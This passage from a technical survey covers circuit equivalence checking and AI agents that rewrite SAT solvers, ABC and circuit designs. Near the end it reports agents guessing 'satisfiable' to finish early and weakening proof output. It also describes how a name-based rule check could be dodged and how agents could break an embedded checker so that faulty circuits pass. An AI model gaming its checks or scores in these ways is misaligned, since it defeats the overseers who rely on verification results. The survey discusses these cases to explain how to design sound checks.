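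The bugs the paper explains in detail were errors about what the program meant, which a proof log would not reveal. Ordinary synthesis starts from RTL, which is simpler than SystemC, so a checker for netlists may have fewer such errors, but it has the same weakness. Herklotz and Wickerson used the open-source synthesis tool Yosys to prepare designs for their equivalence checks, including those that tested Yosys itself. If Yosys misread a line of RTL in the same way during synthesis and during this preparation, the check would pass. They suggest comparing Yosys's netlist with one from another synthesis tool, so that Yosys only has to read netlists.

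The checker can also share internal methods with the synthesis tool. Mishchenko and colleagues simplify the miter with rewriting methods developed for synthesis, which solved one industrial problem quickly after other methods had run for hours. If the synthesis tool uses the same code, an error in that code could affect both the netlist and the check.

A checker is less likely to share an error with the synthesis tool if it comes from another company. For example, an older version of Altera's synthesis tool Quartus wrote a netlist together with a script for checking it in Conformal, another company's checker. Two companies can still misunderstand the language standard in the same way, but they are unlikely to make the same programming error.

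### Hints from the synthesis tool

In that arrangement, the tool under test also produces the instructions for its own check. This is common because a checker can finish more often when it has a record of what the synthesis tool did. Synopsys' *Formality Equivalence Checking and Interactive ECO* advertises "independent formal verification" of netlists from the company's own synthesis tools, along with automated guidance from those tools and an automatic setup mode that reduces "false failures" caused by missing or incorrect setup information.

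Guidance weakens the check only if the checker trusts it without verifying it. Suppose the hint is that the register `busy` is now called `r17`. If this is wrong, the two registers' next values will normally differ and the check will fail. If every matched pair has the same starting value and equal next-value logic, the induction holds no matter who suggested the pairs. A hint about how the tool built a multiplier is also harmless if the checker proves the multiplier correct. Such hints are certificates, like the relations in Rinard's credible compilation.

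Other information changes what the checker proves. If the checker follows a hint to treat an input as always 0 or to leave out a block, without proving that this is valid, a wrong hint can hide a real fault. Wrongly matching the circuit's external inputs or outputs can also hide a fault. Two outputs with swapped labels could pass every comparison, although the chip would send each signal to the wrong pin.

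Formality can reject guidance, and Embedded Computing Design's *Formal Verification Flow, Benefits, and Debug on 16 nm Technology* advises engineers to look for rejected commands when a check fails. But an accepted assumption is easier to overlook than a rejected command. If an AI agent writes both the netlist and the hints, it would be important to accept only hints that the checker proves, and to take every assumption from a source other than the agent.

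### Bugs in synthesis tools

Random testing combined with equivalence checks has shown that synthesis tools do produce wrong netlists. Herklotz and Wickerson's tool, Verismith, generates random designs in Verilog, a common language for RTL. It avoids undefined values, so each design has one correct behavior. After synthesis, a solver or ABC compares the netlist with the design. If they differ, Verismith removes parts of the design until a small failing example remains.

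In 18,000 hours of processor time, the researchers found and reported 11 bugs. Seven caused wrong netlists, four of them in Yosys and three in Vivado, a commercial tool for FPGAs. Three made a tool crash, and one was the simulator bug. The share of tests with wrong netlists varied widely:

| Tool | Tests | Wrong netlists |
|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 27.1% |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 2.31% |
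| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 2.36% |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 1.12% |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0% |

These figures do not measure how often synthesis fails on real designs, since the tested designs were random and many failures had the same cause. One Yosys bug affected an expression that shifts the number 1 right by the product of a 3-bit input and 6. For an input of 4, the product is 24, which truncates to 0 in three bits, so the output should be 1. Yosys instead shifted by the full 24, which gave 0.

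The researchers also ran the same designs through four versions of Vivado. The 2017 version fixed some failures but introduced others, and had more in total than the versions before it. The 2018 version also fixed some and added more. A clean result for one version is therefore weak evidence that the next is correct, which is a reason to check each netlist.

Later projects continue to find bugs. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* describes a tool that inserts logic from older designs into test programs without changing what the programs should do. If the variants behave differently after synthesis, the synthesis tool has made a mistake. In five months, the researchers reported 15 bugs in Yosys, Vivado and Quartus, and the vendors confirmed nine as new.

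After synthesis, a *place-and-route* tool decides where each part of the netlist goes on the chip and how to connect the parts, and it may also optimize the logic again. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, note that most checks are over by then. They gave AMD's Vivado 57,316 random netlists and compared the logic before and after. About 3.3 percent of the netlists failed, and the researchers traced these failures to two bugs. In one, Vivado replaced an input that was always 1 with a constant 0. AMD has fixed this bug but has not yet confirmed the other.

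The SAT solver proved only about 7 percent of the results equivalent within its time limit. For most of the rest, the researchers simulated 100,000 random inputs and presumed the result correct if they saw no difference. Simulation never found a fault that the solver had missed, but most of these netlists remain unproven. The method compares only the logic, so it could not detect an error in the placement or wiring.

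### What can go wrong in use

According to Embedded Computing Design, a commercial check can succeed, fail, be inconclusive or never run because of a setup problem. A failure may also come from the setup rather than the netlist. The most common source of confusion is a register with no match in the other version of the design, perhaps because the synthesis tool merged two registers that always held the same value, or deleted one that had no effect. The engineer must then find out whether the change was correct.

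Registers also cause false alarms when they match. The checker treats their stored values as free inputs, so it covers combinations that never occur in operation. Suppose two registers are never both 1, and the synthesis tool used this fact to simplify the logic. The checker will report a difference for the case where both are 1, unless someone proves that the case is impossible.

*Don't-care values* raise a similar problem. A designer may write in the RTL that an output doesn't matter for some input, which lets the synthesis tool choose whichever value saves gates. The check should then be whether the netlist refines the RTL, as with undefined behavior in LLVM, rather than whether the two are strictly equivalent. If the input does occur, the chip may do something that never appeared when the designer simulated the RTL, even though the check was correct.

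Engineers often treat a memory or a purchased component as a *black box*, and sometimes have to because its contents are secret. The checker confirms that both versions of the design send the box the same inputs and assumes that it returns the same outputs, so it misses any fault inside. Cosgrove and colleagues could not test Quartus partly because it uses encrypted components. Herklotz and Wickerson had to switch off some of Quartus's optimizations for the same reason. They found no faults in Quartus, but that result does not cover those optimizations.

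Wrong constraints are more dangerous because they can turn a failure into a pass. Engineers can use constraints to limit the check to normal operation, for example by fixing a test signal at 0. If someone mistakenly fixes the input a at 0 in the opening example, both a AND (b OR c) and the faulty a AND (b XOR c) always give 0, so the checker accepts the faulty netlist. If two constraints contradict each other, no input satisfies both, and any netlist passes.

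Even with a correct setup, the check takes the RTL as given, so it cannot reveal a designer's mistake there. It also ignores timing, because the miter has no clock and no delays. If a signal takes too long to pass through the gates leading to a register, the register stores the value before it has settled. Engineers need a timing analysis to find this fault.

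## Circuits whose registers have changed: sequential equivalence checking

A combinational check requires each register in the netlist to have a counterpart in the RTL that stores the same values. Several useful optimizations break this match.

*Retiming* moves registers across gates. For example, if two registers feed an AND gate, a synthesis tool can replace them with a single register after the gate. This can reduce the number of registers or shorten the slowest path between registers, which allows a faster clock. *Clock gating* saves power by stopping a register's clock when nothing will use its next value, so the register keeps an old value where the original circuit would have loaded a new one. A tool can also remove *redundant registers*, such as one that always holds 0 or always holds the same value as another.

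After such changes, a checker has to compare the circuits' outputs over time. *Sequential Equivalence Check beyond Clock Gating Verification* (Feng, Chen and Li) defines two designs as sequentially equivalent if they produce the same outputs on every clock cycle, given the same inputs and valid initial states.

### The product machine

The checker first joins the two circuits into a *product machine*, which is a miter that keeps the registers of both circuits. A state of the product machine consists of the values in all these registers. It is *reachable* if some sequence of inputs leads to it from the initial state. The condition to prove is:

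for every reachable state s and every input x: the outputs of the two circuits agree.

A checker that considered unreachable states could raise false alarms. In the AND-gate example, the outputs would differ if both old registers held 1 and the new one held 0, but a correct retiming never leads to that combination.

The obvious method is to explore the reachable states one clock tick at a time, but there can be far too many states. Two circuits with 100 registers each have 2^200 combined states, or about 1.6 × 10^60. BDDs can represent large sets of states compactly, but the exploration may still need a huge number of ticks. *Sequential Equivalence Checking without State Space Traversal* (van Eijk, 1998) reports results from running such a program on standard benchmarks. Comparing a circuit of 16 registers with an optimized version with 34 took 65,536 steps. For a circuit of 32 registers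 and its optimized version with 74, the program ran out of time or memory.

### Proving a retimed circuit correct

Induction can avoid this search. Here is the AND-gate example in full:

```
Original                          Retimed
at each tick:  r1 = a             at each tick:  r = a AND b
               r2 = b
at all times:  out = r1 AND r2    at all times:  out = r
```

All registers start at 0. The claim is that r = r1 AND r2 in every reachable state. Jiang and Hung, in *Inductive Equivalence Checking under Retiming and Resynthesis*, give three conditions that such a claim must meet:

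1. It holds in the initial state. Here 0 = 0 AND 0.
2. If it holds before a clock tick, it holds afterwards. At the tick, r becomes a AND b, r1 becomes a and r2 becomes b, so r = r1 AND r2 again.
3. Wherever it holds, the outputs agree. The original outputs r1 AND r2, and the retimed circuit outputs r.

A claim that meets the first two conditions is an *inductive invariant*. With the third, it proves the circuits equivalent.

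Now suppose the tool starts r at 1 by mistake. The second and third conditions still hold, but the first fails because 0 AND 0 is 0, not 1. In the first clock cycle, the original circuit outputs 0 and the retimed circuit outputs 1. They agree in every later cycle, so a test that skipped the first cycle would miss the error. A single wrong cycle can matter, for instance if the output triggers a write to memory.

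When a tool moves registers forward across a gate, it can compute the new starting value by applying the gate to the old ones. Moving registers backward is harder, and correct starting values do not always exist, as Seufert and Scholl note in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026). Suppose one register stores x AND y and starts at 1, while another stores x OR y and starts at 0. No starting values for x and y give both results, so the tool can't replace these two registers with one for x and one for y.

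Some circuits have no reset signal, so engineers bring them into a known state with a sequence of inputs. Retiming can lengthen this sequence, but *Retiming and Resynthesis* (Jiang and Brayton, 2006) shows that the increase never exceeds the number of registers. For a million registers and a 1 GHz clock, that is at most about a thousandth of a second. No such limit exists if a tool alternates retiming with rewriting the logic between registers.

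### When induction fails on an unreachable state

A claim can be true in every reachable state and still fail the second condition. The next example is a smaller version of one from Seufert and Scholl. The tool has moved the first of two registers backward across an AND gate:

```
Original                          Retimed
at each tick:  u = a AND b        at each tick:  p = a
               v = u                             q = b

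z = p AND q
at all times:  out = v            at all times:  out = z
```

All registers start at 0, and the claim is v = z. The claim holds in the state where v, z and u are 0 and p and q are 1, but at the next tick v stays 0 and z becomes 1. The circuits never enter this state, because u always equals p AND q. The induction fails because the claim does not include this fact.

The remedy is to prove a stronger claim, v = z *and* u = p AND q. Suppose the claim holds before a tick. At the tick, u becomes a AND b, and so does p AND q. v takes the old value of u, and z takes the old value of p AND q, which were equal by assumption. Both parts of the claim therefore hold after the tick.

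Another remedy is to assume that the outputs agreed for several cycles in a row. Two cycles are enough here, because no state leads to the troublesome one. But Seufert and Scholl describe a retimed circuit that can alternate indefinitely between two unreachable states, with equal outputs, before an input leads to a mismatch. No number of cycles rules this out unless the checker also requires all the states in the sequence to be different.

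### Guessing all the equal signals at once

A real circuit may need thousands of extra facts like u = p AND q. Van Eijk's method finds many of them automatically by guessing which signals are always equal and proving all the guesses in one induction:

1. Group the signals that are equal in the initial state for every input.
2. Assume that the signals in each group are equal in the current cycle, and test whether they must also be equal in the next.
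3. Split every group that fails the test, and repeat step 2 with the new groups.
4. When no group splits, check that the remaining equalities make the circuits' outputs agree.

In the example, the relevant signals are the five registers and the AND gate in the retimed circuit, here called w. All six start at 0:

| | Groups |
|---|---|
| Initial state | {u, v, p, q, w, z} |
| After round 1 | {u, w}, {v, z}, {p}, {q} |
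| After round 2 | no change |

In round 1, u and w stay equal because both become a AND b. The signals v and z take the old values of u and w, which are equal by assumption, so they stay equal too. But p becomes a and q becomes b, which can differ, so round 2 assumes only that u = w and v = z. This weaker assumption is still enough to prove that both pairs stay equal. Since v and z are the outputs, the circuits are equivalent.

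This reasoning assumes the equalities in one cycle and proves them in the next, so it isn't circular. But the proof that one pair is equal may depend on a guess about another pair, and if that guess fails, the method has to test the surviving pairs again. SAT sweeping of combinational logic avoids this by proving each pair equal before using it.

Sometimes the necessary fact involves a signal that neither circuit contains. If the retimed circuit carried a and b through two registers each and combined them only at the output, no signal in it would equal u. Van Eijk's program can add the missing AND gate to its model, without changing either circuit, and then look for equal signals again.

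Van Eijk tested the method on 26 benchmark circuits and their retimed and optimized versions. It proved 24 pairs equivalent, while the state-exploring program proved 17. For one pair, the time fell from 45 minutes to 2 seconds. On average, only 54 percent of the signals in the original circuit had a counterpart in the optimized one, so the method does not need a complete match. The method is sound, but it can fail to prove that two equivalent circuits are equivalent.

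### What repeated changes do to the problem

Jiang and Brayton studied tools that retime a circuit, rewrite the logic between its registers, and repeat these steps any number of times. They showed that, without a record of the tool's steps, deciding whether one circuit could have come from the other is *PSPACE-complete*, like sequential equivalence checking in general. Some had conjectured that this special case would be easier. An algorithm can solve a PSPACE-complete problem with a moderate amount of memory, but may need exponential time. Researchers believe that such problems are harder than co-NP-complete ones such as combinational equivalence.

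With a history of the rewriting and retiming steps, a checker can examine each one separately. Rewriting leaves the registers in place, so a rewriting step needs only a combinational check, and retiming leaves the gates and their connections unchanged. The whole problem becomes co-NP-complete when the history is complete. Jiang and Brayton therefore advise engineers to record the steps or check the circuit after each one.

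Jiang and Hung studied which circuit changes induction over signal pairs can verify without a history. Van Eijk's method always succeeds if the tool only retimed the circuit or only rewrote its logic. Jiang and Hung extended this guarantee to retiming, then rewriting, then retiming again, by also comparing signals from neighboring clock cycles. If a tool rewrites the logic twice with retiming in between, the original and final circuits may have no matching signals left.

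Mishchenko and Brayton's *Recording Synthesis History for Sequential Verification* (2008) presents a format in which a synthesis tool can record its work for the checker. On large designs, checking with this record was much faster and more reliable than with a general sequential checker. Mishchenko and Brayton argue that when synthesis and checking are kept separate, checks may become intractable, and tools leave out strong optimizations because they are hard to check.

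### IBM's checker for changes made by hand

Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues explain in *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* that when designers had only a combinational checker, changing the registers often meant repeating the functional tests for the whole design. These tests took a long time and were incomplete, so designers sometimes kept an inferior circuit rather than risk a late bug.

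Their 2006 paper describes IBM's checker, SixthSense. IBM's processor designers made most of these optimizations by hand, so no synthesis tool could supply a history. SixthSense uses a loop like van Eijk's, but tries many methods on each suspected pair, because the loop has to discard any equality it cannot prove, even a true one. Discarding a true equality weakens the assumption for all the others and can make the whole proof fail.

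The program consists of modules that each simplify the problem and pass it on. One module retimes the product machine. Kuehlmann and Baumgartner had introduced this idea in 2001, in *Transformation-Based Verification Using Generalized Retiming*, to reduce the number of registers a checker must handle. Other modules merge equal gates or isolate a small part of the circuit. When a later module finds an answer, the earlier ones translate it back into a result for the original circuits. The hardest problems can need dozens of modules in sequence, and another program learns by trial and error which order works.

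Baumgartner and colleagues report three examples:

| Design | Registers before | Registers after | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector and scalar unit | 82,151 | 82,165 | 85 minutes |
| Instruction unit | 132,081 | 109,493 | 40 minutes |
| 64-bit multiplier | 1,623 | 2,145 | 6.1 hours |

The two designs in the first pair have almost the same number of registers, but 17,062 registers had no match. For the instruction unit, SixthSense reduced a problem with nearly 240,000 registers until the largest remaining piece had fewer than 600. The multiplier took the longest, although it was by far the smallest. By then IBM had used the checker many thousands of times, and it had exposed "far too many design flaws to count". The paper doesn't break down these flaws, so it is better evidence that the method works on large designs than of how often designers make mistakes.

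Many of the designs IBM compared were not strictly equivalent. A clock-gated unit may output different values while it is idle, and a redesign may add a pipeline stage that delays every result. Engineers therefore specified when SixthSense should compare the outputs, or added logic to compensate for the delay. As with the constraints in a combinational check, a mistake in either can hide a real fault.

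### Reducing clock gating to a combinational check

Clock gating often leaves every register with a counterpart, although the two no longer store the same values. Take a register d for data and a register f for a flag that shows whether the data is valid:

```
Original (A)                      Clock-gated (B)
at each tick:  d = x              at each tick:  if (valid) d = x
               f = valid                         f = valid
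at all times:  out = f AND d      at all times:  out = f AND d
```

When "valid" is 0, d keeps its old value in B, but f becomes 0 and hides the difference. An ordinary combinational check would reject B because the next value of d differs between the two circuits.

*Combinational Techniques for Sequential Equivalence Checking* (Savoj, Berthelot and colleagues, 2010) proved that a slightly longer combinational check can be enough. The checker compares one cycle of B followed by one cycle of A with two cycles of A, for every possible set of starting values. If the outputs agree in both cycles and the registers agree at the end, A and B are equivalent. In the example, only d can differ after the first cycle, and only if f is 0, so the second output is 0 either way. At the second tick, A loads a new value into d, which removes the difference.

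Two cycles are enough because the result can be applied repeatedly to an endless run of A. The check shows that replacing the first cycle with B changes no output. The same is then true of the second cycle, the third and so on, until only B is left. If a difference takes longer to disappear, the checker can use more cycles of A.

A similar test, which compares A, B, A with A, A, A, can pass circuits that are not equivalent. Savoj and colleagues found two small circuits for which this happens. The extra cycle of A in front is meant to exclude register values that never occur. But when B runs on its own, the cycle before it is also B, which may produce values that A would have excluded.

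The researchers tried the valid test on six industrial designs with between 6,506 and 15,284 registers. Engineers had justified the clock gating in these designs with intuitive rather than formal arguments. The test proved all six correct, taking about two minutes or less on each. The general sequential checker in ABC finished on only three and took about 30 times as long on those. Since every design was correct, the experiment measured the test's speed but not its ability to catch faults. If the test fails, the circuits may still be equivalent.

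Savoj and colleagues note that most companies insist on checking the result even when a transformation has a published proof, because the software that performs the transformation may have bugs. The proofs can be wrong too. Zhou (2009) recounts in *Retiming and Resynthesis with Sweep Are Complete for Sequential Transformations* that a 1990 proof about how much retiming and rewriting can achieve was wrong. Researchers corrected it in 1998, and Jiang and Brayton then found a mistake in the correction.

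### Limiting the synthesis tool to what a checker can prove

IBM's checker had to handle whatever changes designers made, but a synthesis tool can be restricted to changes that a checker can always prove. Mishchenko, Case and colleagues (2008) built such a tool, which uses induction to find signals that are equal in every reachable state and then merges them. A separate prover that also uses induction can always confirm the result, in about the time the synthesis took. On 50 industrial benchmarks, the tool reduced the number of registers by 32 percent and the area by 15 percent on average, without making the circuits slower.

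Commercial tools were slower to adopt this approach, although they supported some special cases. Netolická, in *Equivalence checking of retimed circuits*, describes how Synopsys's checker Formality already handled many retimed circuits by 2005. In 2024, researchers from Synopsys and the Swiss university EPFL presented what they call the first industrial flow for sequential synthesis in general. According to Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues, in *Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow*, it combines the two kinds of checker:

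1. The synthesis tool records each region where it changed the registers, with the netlist before and after, the starting values, and a list of registers that it merged or replaced with constants.
2. A combinational checker compares the "before" netlist and the starting values with the reference.
3. A sequential checker compares the "before" netlist with the "after" netlist, proving each listed merger or constant before using it.
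4. If both checks succeed, the "after" netlist replaces that part of the reference, and the combinational checker continues.

The computationally intensive sequential check therefore covers only small regions. Each accepted result becomes part of the reference for later checks, so one false acceptance could affect every check after it.

On ten commercial designs, the new synthesis steps reduced area by 2.0 percent and power by 1.9 percent on average, with maximum savings of 3.6 and 5.4 percent. The steps added 1.2 percent to the running time of the design flow. The checker proved the changes correct in all ten designs, whereas the company's standard checker could not verify them. The savings are much smaller than those from 2008, perhaps partly because Testa and colleagues measured finished layouts against a current commercial flow. They do not report whether the checker ever caught an error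 in the new synthesis code.

For years, weak checkers limited what designers and tools could do, and much of the progress came from building the synthesis tool and the checker together. Building them together makes them more likely to share code or assumptions, though it does not in itself weaken the check.

### Shared code and shared assumptions

In both projects, the synthesis tool and the checker use induction to find equal signals, so any code they shared would carry the same risk as in combinational checking. Seufert and Scholl raise a related concern about checkers that retime the circuits before comparing them. Such a checker relies on its own unproved retiming code to check whether another tool's retiming was correct.

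Their program solves this by producing a certificate. Like van Eijk's program, it first guesses which signals are equal. It then passes the guesses to IC3, a general algorithm for proving that a circuit never enters a bad state. When the induction fails on an unreachable state, IC3 can prove the state unreachable and add this fact to the claim. Wrong or missing guesses therefore slow the proof but in principle never prevent it. The final claim is an inductive invariant, and a separate program called Certifaiger only has to test the three conditions.

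One version of the program first moves all registers as far forward as possible so that more of them match. It then translates the invariant back, step by step, into one for the original circuits. Since Certifaiger checks this translated invariant, a bug in the retiming code can cause a rejected certificate but not a false acceptance.

This version proved equivalence for all 21 retimed benchmark circuits. The general checker rIC3, which also produces certificates and has won recent competitions, failed on more than half of them, although it used 16 processor threads instead of one. When the synthesis tool had also rewritten the logic, ABC's sequential checker was usually faster than Seufert and Scholl's program, but it provides no certificate, and it failed on a USB circuit that their program proved. Certifaiger checked all but three certificates in less than ten seconds each, so independent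 checking added little time.

A certificate can't expose a wrong assumption that the synthesis tool and the checker share. Starting values are the clearest example. The RTL gives no starting value for a register without a reset, so Testa and colleagues' synthesis tool first sets all such registers to 0 and optimizes the circuit. If this changes nothing, it tries 1 instead. The checker has to use the same values, so its proof does not cover a chip in which one of these registers powers up with a different value.

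## AI agents that rewrite a SAT solver and a synthesis tool

Most of the circuit checks described so far depend on a SAT solver, and several of them run in ABC, an open-source program for synthesis and verification. Language-model agents have now rewritten a SAT solver and a synthesis tool. The researchers checked the output of each new version rather than proving the version itself correct.

### SATLUTION

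*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system in which agents edit an entire SAT solver. The system started with five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and ran for 70 cycles. In each cycle, a planning agent studied earlier results and decided what to change, and a coding agent made the changes. Both agents used Claude models.

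Each new version had to pass three gates before its speed counted:

1. **Build.** The solver has to compile.
2. **Small formulas.** It runs on 115 simple formulas and must not crash or give a wrong answer.
3. **Checked answers.** It runs on a larger set of past competition problems. If it reports that a formula is satisfiable, a program substitutes its solution into the formula. If it reports that no solution exists, it must supply a DRAT log, which an external proof checker tests.

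When a version failed, the agents received the details and tried to repair the code. Versions that passed then ran on all 400 problems of the 2024 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem.

The third gate checks the solver's output against the formula. The checks don't use the solver's code, so they worked equally well after the agents had changed more than 12,000 lines of it.

The researchers then ran the best versions on the 2025 competition's problems, which had not been used during the editing. The top three solved 347, 345 and 344 problems. The competition's winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, solved 334 on the same machines (its official count, on other hardware, was 327). The winner's developers had also used language models to improve it, according to their description, reposted by 海阔凭鱼跃越 (2025) as *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers via Population Evolution*, although Yu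 and colleagues call it human-designed. SATLUTION cost less than $20,000, most of it for running the solvers.

Along the way, 11 versions crashed on some of the 400 problems, four failed functional tests or proof checks, and nine were much slower than before. No version that passed all the gates gave a wrong answer on a competition problem. The researchers wrote the answer checks by hand and often had to step in when the agents could not fix a wrong answer or a memory error.

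### Rules and scores

The agents also worked under fixed written rules that prohibited tuning the solver to individual problems, basing answers on predictions, and leaving out proofs. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without the rules, seven failed and eight produced much slower solvers. In such trials, the agents tried stopping the search early and guessing that the formula was satisfiable, and some edits accidentally weakened the proof output.

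A guess of "satisfiable" comes with no solution to substitute into the formula, so the third gate would reject it even without a rule against guessing. The rules mainly saved time, and they were easier to get around than the gates. One script that enforced them searched the code for names such as "predictive_sat", so an agent could evade it by choosing another name.

Checking early also saved time. In the first experiments, the researchers checked answers only after a complete benchmark run, so each faulty version wasted at least an hour and a half, and its results misled the agents when they planned the next change.

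Correct answers do not guarantee that a solver has improved in a useful way. The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average solving time with each unsolved problem counted as twice the time limit. Yu and colleagues withheld this score from the agents until after cycle 33 because they feared the agents would find odd optimizations to "trick" it instead of making the solver better in general. Until then, the agents received other measures as feedback, such as how many problems the solver finished within various time limits.

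The choice of measure affected the agents' work. When the feedback emphasized the number of problems solved, they concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas. After the feedback included PAR-2 and more detailed timings, they shifted to satisfiable formulas, which have slightly more influence on the score. A proof checker could not have detected this shift because every answer was still correct. The results on the 2025 problems are the best evidence that the agents had not merely tuned the solver to the 2024 problems.

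*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) let the model change much less, only seven functions of a solver built for the purpose. The resulting solvers were fast on the kind of problem they were tuned for but did not transfer well to others. One generated function stored data in variables that all copies of the solver in a process would share. This caused no trouble in the experiments, which ran one solver per process, but Sun and colleagues warn that it would be a problem in a parallel solver.

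### Using a solver that nobody has proved correct

The gates tested each SATLUTION solver on a few hundred formulas, and it could still be wrong on a new one. But its users can check each new answer the same way the researchers did, so they do not have to trust the solver.

The SAT Competition already checks solvers' answers instead of trusting them. Every solver in the main track must supply a certificate whether it answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", according to the competition's *Competition Tracks*. The 2026 contest added categories for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, with the same rules. Under the *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, the organizers disqualify a solver for one wrong answer or certificate. They also provide verified checkers for proofs that no solution exists, according to the competition's *Output Format*.

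An "unsatisfiable" answer is much weaker without a certificate. A 2026 contest for pseudo-Boolean solvers, which handle sums of true-or-false variables, accepted "unsatisfiable" unless another solver had found a solution. The results page, PB Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO*, warns that these answers are not reliable. This check misses a wrong answer if every solver makes the same mistake or only one finishes.

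Proof checking can slow a solver down. In the 2026 SAT Competition, a version of the parallel solver Mallob that checked its proofs while running performed significantly worse than the main Mallob entry (KIT, 2026). But the two versions also used different solvers internally, so the checking may not account for the whole difference.

### Agents that edit ABC

In *Autonomous Evolution of EDA Tools*, Yu and Ren (2026) applied the same approach to ABC. Their copy has more than 1.2 million lines of C, far more than a SAT solver. A planning agent directs three coding agents. One is responsible for the optimizations, one for the order in which ABC applies them, and one for the *mapper*, which chooses the physical gates for a circuit.

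After every change, the system compiles ABC, optimizes the benchmark circuits and uses ABC's own "cec" and "dsat" commands to compare each result with the original circuit. The agents do not move registers, so a combinational check is enough even for circuits that have them. Any mismatch ends the cycle, and the agents receive the counterexample or error as feedback.

The system measures area and delay only after these checks, because a faulty optimization can score very well on both. For example, a tool that replaced every output with a constant 0 would produce tiny, fast circuits. If the system measured quality first, the agents would treat this change as a success and build on it.

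Yu and Ren scored each version by area and delay combined, where lower is better:

| Parts the agents rewrote | Relative score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Mapper | 0.988 |
| Order of optimizations | 0.962 |
| Optimizations | 0.957 |
| All three | 0.917 |

The total improvement was therefore 8.3 percent. The starting version already included extensions from earlier research, and ABC without them scored 1.21, so the earlier work contributed more than the agents did.

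Each cycle took two to three hours on 87 machines and cost $60 to $80 in model use. The total model cost was about $2,400, more than half of which paid for the agents' first reading of the code.

The agents did best when they refined methods that ABC already had, for instance by adjusting a threshold or adding a condition. Entirely new algorithms failed more often, because of compilation errors, crashes or subtle mistakes that the agents could not fix. The system discarded most changes that made the circuits worse. Yu and Ren do not report how many versions failed the equivalence check, so it is hard to judge how much that check contributed.

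### A checker inside the code being edited

SATLUTION's proof checker is separate from the solver that the agents edit, so if an edit damages the solver's proofs, the checker will reject them. In the ABC project, the equivalence checker is part of the program that the agents edit, and Yu and Ren do not mention using an unmodified copy.

The main protection is that each coding agent may change files only in its own directory. This works only if the checker's code is outside those directories. Yu and Ren do not say that it is, and in the public version of ABC, part of the code behind the "cec" command is in "src/base/abci", the directory assigned to the agent that edits the optimizations. The planning agent may also propose relaxing rules that block useful changes, within certain safety constraints, so the directory limits are reliable only if those constraints include them.

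Even strict directory limits would not isolate the checker completely. Yu and Ren point out that ABC's parts share data structures, so a small change in one can have unexpected effects in another. C also does not prevent one part of a program from overwriting another part's memory, so if the optimizer and the checker run in the same process, a memory error in the optimizer could change the checker's result.

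An agent could break the checker by accident, for example with an edit that makes it report "equivalent" when it runs out of time. Some faulty circuits will then pass, and a few will be smaller than the correct ones. The system keeps whichever version scores best, so it may keep this one because its checker is broken. Agents made this kind of edit in the SATLUTION trials, where they accidentally damaged proof output, but there a separate program could detect the damage.

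The researchers could easily protect the checker from the agents' edits by saving a copy of ABC from before the first edit and running it as a separate program that reads the circuits from files. They would still need another company's checker or logged proofs like Kissat's to guard against older errors that the optimizer and the checker share.

### Why later circuits need their own check

Even if a separate checker confirms every benchmark output, the synthesis tool may still produce an incorrect circuit later. The agents could have introduced a rewriting rule that is wrong only for some arrangement of gates that no benchmark contains.

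If engineers check every netlist against its RTL, as they usually do, a version of ABC rewritten by agents needs no more trust than the original. However, more of these checks may be inconclusive, because a stronger optimizer may leave fewer matching signals for SAT sweeping.

The improvement in quality may not carry over to other circuits either. Yu and Ren measured it mostly on the benchmark families that had guided the agents, whereas SATLUTION's researchers used problems from a later competition. This is a smaller concern, because a circuit that passes the equivalence check is correct even if its quality is disappointing.

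### Agents that rewrite circuits

When agents edit a circuit instead of a tool, engineers can directly check the design that will go on the chip. In an early example, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the Verilog code for a TPU, Google's AI chip, removing unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit used to multiply matrices.

Removing bits is correct only if they could never affect the result. For example, the sum of four 8-bit numbers is at most 1,020, which fits in 10 bits. If a designer has reserved 11, the top bit is always 0 and can safely be removed. The sum of five such numbers can reach 1,275, which needs all 11 bits, so removing the top bit would be a mistake.

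Google required the new circuit to pass "robust verification methods", and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct. The company's synthesis tools later found the same simplification independently, so the rewrite mainly introduced it earlier in the design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the company now uses the agent regularly in TPU design and has put another of the agent's circuits, described as "counterintuitive", into its next generation of chips. The announcement does not explain how engineers checked that circuit. A surprising design needs a formal check more than most, because reviewers can't rely on recognizing a familiar structure.

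*RTLScout* (Arnold, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, developed at Huawei, that repeatedly rewrites a circuit and receives measurements of its area and delay. Its main task was a multiplier for 16-bit floating-point numbers, which has to handle rounding, infinities and very small values correctly. The system reduced the starting design's area by up to 34 percent and its delay by up to 38 percent, though these two results came from different circuits.

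The researchers tested every candidate on about 18.9 million pairs of inputs, less than half a percent of the possible pairs. For the best designs, they then simulated the finished gates on all 2^32 pairs, about 4.3 billion. This is as conclusive as an equivalence proof if the simulator and the model of correct multiplication are right. It also catches mistakes by ABC and the other synthesis tools, because it tests the gates they produced. All verification for the multiplier cost 41 cents, out of a total of $65.

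Larger circuits have too many inputs for this method, so the evidence for them varies:

| Design | Tests on each candidate | Additional check of the best designs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point multiplier | 18.9 million input pairs | All 4.3 billion pairs |
| 32-bit floating-point adder | 16 million input pairs | None reported |
| Dot-product unit | 2 million inputs | None reported |
| 12 public benchmark designs | At least 10,000 inputs | Equivalence check |
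| Two 32-bit multipliers from the same benchmark | At least 10,000 inputs | 1 million simulated inputs |

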